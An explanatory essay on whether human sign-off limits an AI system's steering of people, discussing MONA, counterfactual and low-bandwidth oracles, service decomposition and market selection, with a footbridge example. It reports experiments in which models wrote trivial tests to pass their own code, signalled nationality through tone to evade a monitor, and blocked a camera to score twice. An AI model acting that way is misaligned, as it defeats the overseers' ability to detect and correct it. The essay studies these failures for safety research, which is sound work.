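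A human handoff stops an AI's steering only if nothing that happens after the person's decision helps select the AI's output. This selection can happen while the system is running, during training, or when a developer decides which version to keep.

Suppose the footbridge system sends a checking engineer its drawings and a report. What it can gain depends on the score.

| What selects the drawings and report | Does swaying the engineer pay? | Does influencing later events pay? |
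|---|---|---|
| An automated test of the design | No | No |
| The engineer's signature | Yes | No |
| Whether the bridge opens | Yes | Yes |

If the system is scored only on whether the engineer signs, the handoff meets the condition. The system then has an incentive to sway the engineer but not the contractor or the mayor, because what they do next doesn't affect its score. This kind of handoff therefore limits how far the steering reaches. To protect the engineer too, developers have to keep the signature out of the score, as path-specific objectives try to do.

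### Training on forecasts instead of results

A training method from Google DeepMind tries to meet this condition. *MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system that works in steps learns to choose each action for the total reward that follows,

$$r_i + \gamma r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. An early action can therefore get credit for a trick that pays off only several steps later. MONA trains each action on

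$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

alone. Here $r_i^{I}$ is any immediate reward, and $r_i^{A}$ is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later.

The system takes one step, and the overseer judges how promising it looks without seeing its results. Training then adjusts that step using only the judgement and any immediate reward, and the process repeats. The system can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

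Suppose the footbridge system first chooses the load tests its design must pass and then produces the design. Ordinary training rewards it for choosing easy tests, because a design that passes them is easier to produce. With MONA, the reward for choosing the tests depends only on the overseer's judgment of that choice, so easy tests increase the reward only if the overseer can't tell that they are easy.

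One of the method's three experiments closely resembles this. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a small programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the model typically submitted the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model's programs earned less reward in training but did better on good tests the researchers had held back.

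In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it on the basis of the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned one point and a wrong one lost a point, so the best average score without using nationality was

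$$0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 1 = 0.4 .$$

A monitoring program penalised any discussion of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model hardly ever triggered the monitor but scored almost perfectly, because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described the same finances more negatively when the researchers changed the applicant from Welsh to English. With MONA, it scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference.

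In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that discussing nationality earned a reward, but the model still conveyed it only through tone. The monitor therefore didn't cause the model to avoid stating nationality. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began.

The third experiment used a simulated agent on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into the hole, and a camera was supposed to end the game after the first one. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera and score twice. With MONA, the agent pushed in one box, as intended.

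### What MONA gives up

Systems trained with MONA almost always earn less of the reward that developers can observe. In the loan experiment, this was intended because the missing reward came from using nationality. In other cases, the system would miss good strategies that no overseer could recognise in advance. The researchers' example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, that baffled top players in 2016 and turned out to be brilliant. A bridge-design system trained with MONA might similarly never learn to propose an unusual shape that works for reasons its engineers can't yet follow. The researchers didn't recommend the method for the systems of 2025, because developers could usually still notice cheating and correct it.

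MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that fit into a single step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. For the footbridge, if one step is a complete design with its report, a misleading report is a single-step trick. The overseer's approval is still part of the score, so the system still gains by making the work look better than it is. The researchers suggest making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately, which would mean showing the engineer many intermediate decisions instead of one finished design and report.

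The protection also fails if approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers had a separate model, which was not being trained, make a decision from each summary, and they used the result as the approval score. The system again learned to signal nationality through tone. The researchers expect a prediction market, in which people bet on outcomes, to have a similar problem. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then reward the signaling without knowing about it.

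A human overseer's decisions can also come to depend on results. In the online discussion of *MONA*, a commenter points out that a weak model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept all of a stronger model's advice. An engineer whose employer rewards projects that finish on time might learn to do the same.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studied how the approval is constructed. Data released with the original work confirm the main contrast in the camera experiment. The agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training. With MONA, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. The MONA version used a nearly ideal overseer, which the researchers had calculated from the intended behaviour. Heath replaced this overseer with programs trained on examples to predict whether the agent would behave as intended or cheat. In the best of these runs,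 the agent never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

This isn't yet evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. Longer training could make the agent more useful or teach it to exploit errors in the learned approval.

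### Answers that nobody reads

A different approach is to reward a system only for answers that people never see. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to an "oracle", an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes the worst case, in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and some answer would persuade people to release it.

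Their counterfactual oracle writes an answer, and a random event then decides what happens to it. Usually, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people read the answer afterwards. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automated process waits to see what actually happens and scores the prediction. The reward is

$$R = I_E \times S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the true value and $o$ is the oracle's answer. The score $S$ could be $-(F-o)^2$, which is highest on average when the oracle reports the expected value of $F$. Answers that people read earn nothing, and the answers that earn a reward can't influence anyone. This meets the firebreak condition and also removes the incentive to sway the reader, as long as the oracle can't manipulate the automated process.

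Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 imaginary companies whose profits depend partly on what the oracle predicts. If people see the prediction, a company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would do best by predicting 10.5, because

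$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5 .$$

The prediction would be perfectly accurate only because the oracle had made it come true. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict the profits companies would make if nobody saw its forecasts, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its published forecasts stayed wrong because people reacted to them.

That is a drawback for an investor but can be an advantage for someone worried about a disaster. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when we ask about future risks, we want warnings that help us prevent what they predict. For example, a city could ask how far its new footbridge would sway if nobody acted on the answer, then add dampers to reduce the sway.

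But someone has to find out the truth in the erased cases. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if people would test the treatment after an erasure. The city would sometimes have to build the footbridge, or at least test a realistic model of it, without reading the oracle's report. It also couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by putting them only in the world model that the system uses for planning. People can then read every answer, but the answers are only as good as the system's model of what would happen if no one read them.

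### Answers too short to persuade

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe. An engineer could prepare eight footbridge designs and have the system pick one. Its answer would contain at most three bits of information, too little for flattery or a misleading report.

This handoff doesn't by itself stop the system from steering people, because its reward can still depend on what they do with the answer. If the system is scored on the regulator's approval, it can pick whichever of the eight designs looks safest to the regulator. An answer can also make itself come true, as when investors buy a share because the oracle named it. The short list limits how much the system can influence people, but it doesn't reduce the incentive to influence them.

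Short answers might also combine to form a dangerous message, even if every short answer is safe by itself. Two five-bit answers, for example, can together pick out any of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ messages. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want each oracle to maximize only its next reward, and people to settle that reward before asking another question.

Some questions have no obvious right answer to score. If the oracle recommends a research project, for instance, the funder can't tell from that project alone how good the advice was. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. People can judge the difference however they like, which makes the design more flexible, but their opinion becomes part of the score again.

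### Separate systems for design and advocacy

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could get very advanced capabilities from many AI services with limited tasks instead of one agent with broad goals. One service might propose footbridge designs and several others look for faults in them, while people choose among the results. A separate department could then make the case to the city.

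Drexler also separated good advice from advice that people accept. An adviser that tries to produce a result has a reason to get its advice accepted, by manipulation if necessary. It has no such reason if it considers only how well the advice would work, assuming the client accepts it. In the earlier example, persuading the engineer scored higher than improving the design. But if we assume acceptance, persuasion scores 0.7 and the better design scores 0.8, so the adviser improves the design.

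This protects only the person whose acceptance the adviser assumes. The footbridge also needs a contractor and a city willing to maintain it, and an adviser that tries to predict whether the bridge will open still has reasons to influence them. Its developers could tell it to assume that everyone cooperates, but it might then recommend a bridge that no city would pay for.

Dividing the work also fails if the company rewards both departments for the same result. A design system rewarded for contracts won gains by producing drawings that help the advocates, including drawings that hide a weakness. The loan experiment shows that the two don't have to agree to cooperate for this to happen. The system there learned to exploit a separate model's reactions because those reactions determined its own reward.

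Even when design and advocacy are fully separated, someone still has to do the advocacy. If an AI system does it, its main job will be to model and influence people, and it may be very good at that. But officials would at least know which system was trying to persuade them. They could limit how much it sends them and ask the design system directly about weaknesses.

### Rules that let a system fail

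Developers can also forbid certain methods, whatever the system would gain from them. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, describes a draft code whose overriding aim is to keep people in meaningful control of AI. The code would apply to Microsoft's in-house AI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). Under the draft, models must not try to evade human oversight, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet training its models on the draft in September 2026. After a public consultation, it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide development from 2027.

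Allowing a planner to fail may matter more than any single ban. If it has to get the footbridge approved, it will look for tactics the bans don't cover, such as choosing a lenient checker instead of deceiving a strict one. It has less reason to do so if it is allowed to report, "I couldn't get this approved within the rules."

Whether a model learns to do this depends on how training scores an honest failure. Suppose a completed task earns 1 point, an honest failure earns $f$, and breaking a rule costs $P$ points if the developer detects it, which happens with probability $d$. If breaking a rule always completes a task that would otherwise fail, it pays when

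$$(1-d) - dP > f .$$

If an honest failure earns nothing and the penalty is 4 points, the developer has to catch at least 20% of violations to remove the incentive to commit them. If an honest failure earns half a point, catching 10% is enough. But if an honest failure earns too much, the model may give up on tasks it could have finished honestly.

### Selection from outside

A system can meet the firebreak condition in training and stop meeting it later because of what its developers and customers decide. If regulators keep rejecting its footbridge designs, the developer will probably adjust or replace it. If a competitor's designs get approved more often, cities may buy the competitor's system instead. Either way, approvals help determine which systems stay in use, even if no system ever received a reward for one.

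Kumar and Garrabrant considered this "outer loop" a weaker pressure than a system's own attempts to please its judges, and Shah's way of counting information in bits helps explain why. A developer who picks the best of 16 versions adds at most four bits of selection, far less than training on millions of scored answers does. But if developers also record which reports got signatures and train the next version on those records, the outer loop becomes ordinary training for approval.

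Even weak selection can have a large effect if it continues for long enough. Suppose one version of the footbridge system persuades the engineer and gets 90% of its designs approved, while another improves the design and gets 70% approved. If each version's sales grow in proportion to its approvals, then after $n$ rounds

$$\frac{\text{persuaders}}{\text{improvers}} = \text{starting ratio} \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.7}\right)^{n} .$$

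If persuaders start with 1% of the market, they have more than half of it after 19 rounds. Nobody has to prefer persuasive systems for this to happen, and the systems don't have to plan it.

The result changes if customers also count failures. If a failed bridge counts against a system as much as a working one counts for it, the persuader in the earlier table scores $0.63 - 0.27 = 0.36$ and the improver scores $0.56 - 0.14 = 0.42$, so the market favours the improver. But an approval may take months while a faulty weld may take decades to crack, so customers will often have to choose a system before they know which bridges fail.

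A developer could reduce this pressure by using independent tests of the designs, instead of approval rates, to choose between versions. That would protect engineers from the developer's own selection, but a company whose designs never got approved would still go out of business. Regulators could help by publishing how often each system's designs turn out to contain faults, which would give customers a better measure than approvals.

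### Plans handed to people

Ngo hoped that an AI could be very useful without acting itself. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he suggested a system that only proposes plans. It could work out how someone might achieve a goal without itself wanting that goal, much as a chess teacher can explain Black's best move without caring who wins. People would read the plan and decide whether to carry it out.

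Yudkowsky replied that the danger comes mainly from the search for plans that work. A powerful search finds actions that lead to a particular outcome, and those actions have much the same results whether a person or a robot carries them out. He also thought people would need to change very little to turn such a planner into a system that acts.

Both arguments depend on how the planner scores a plan. It could score the plan by what would happen if its readers carried it out as written, or by what will happen once they receive it. In the first case, like Drexler's adviser, it gains nothing by persuading them. In the second, it has a reason to leave out anything that might put them off. Ngo's proposal is much safer if developers can make sure the planner scores plans only in the first way.

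But the first question protects only the people who read the plan. Suppose the supporters of London's Garden Bridge had asked such a planner how to get the bridge built. It might have told them to start construction before the mayoral election, so that the next mayor would find the bridge too expensive to cancel. The planner would have been open with its readers, but its plan would still steer the mayor's decision. Yudkowsky is right that the steering is already in the plan, even though the planner never contacts the mayor and may not care whether the bridge exists.

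Readers can refuse a plan like that if they understand it. They would probably understand a ten-step plan, but a plan with thousands of steps might affect officials in ways that no reader notices. To check such a plan, readers need what any effective signatory needs, including time and independent information. They could also ask only for plans they can follow and accept missing some better ones, which is the same trade-off as in MONA.

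The risk from a plan-only AI grows when its search includes people's reactions. Affecting the world through its plans is not enough to make it dangerous. A program that recommends moves in a video game also affects the world, but its best moves can be harmless because its search covers only the game. A system that designs a truss for given loads is similar. It is harder to keep people's reactions out of the search when the question is how to get a bridge built.

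### Institutions as brakes

Even if a system is steering people, slow institutions might limit the damage. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, defend a similar view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which should give people time to find and correct problems. They also expect a growing share of human work to be specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

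They doubted that AI would become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, a prediction that bears directly on premise 4. Signing off a faulty bridge is usually against an engineer's interests, because it could end their career. The experiments in which AI out-argued elite debaters don't settle whether the prediction is right, because the participants had nothing comparable at stake.

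Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had taken a different view of the same obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He agreed that laws, habits and governments would slow AI down at first, and gave nuclear power as an example of a working technology that regulation has held back. But over time, he expected intelligence to find ways around many human constraints, within ethical limits. In medicine, it might improve the clinical trial system, help create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy, or advance the science until trials are less necessary. He thought AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years.

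These routes affect gates differently. Better science gives regulators stronger evidence, so they can approve things sooner without relaxing their standards. A new jurisdiction replaces one gate with another, as Utah did when it waived its prescribing laws for an AI company. That can be good policy if the old rule was too strict, but a planner optimizing only for approval would have just as much reason to use this route if the rule was sound. Amodei was describing AI that respects the law and people's wishes. An AI system without those limits could use the same routes, along with some he wouldn't endorse.

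The two sides have since moved a little closer. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a statement of common ground with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario has AI transforming the world within a few years. They agreed that AI able to do almost everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon, though Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect that to happen. They also agreed that AI systems should not yet make important decisions or control critical systems. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei accepted that adoption is slow and that this gives people more time. But he expected start-ups to either help slower companies adopt AI or take their customers, so the delay might not last.

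The evidence on gates partly supports each of them. The footbridge regulator still requires certificates from people, but the software company that doubled its output let many more changes through without human review. Gates seem most likely to stay in place where the law requires them and someone outside the organisation controls them.

Slow institutions also weaken selection from outside, because they allow fewer rounds of it in a given time. In the earlier example, persuasive systems needed 19 rounds to take over the market. If each round takes three years, which a city might spend on a footbridge, the takeover takes 57 years, long enough for some of the faulty bridges to fail and for customers to notice. If each round is a weekly software update, the takeover takes less than five months.

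A developer doesn't have to wait for real decisions, though. It could train a simulated engineer on years of past approvals and have the footbridge system submit thousands of reports to it overnight. The city's own process would be just as slow, but the system would have had a lot of practice at getting reports approved before a real engineer saw the first one.
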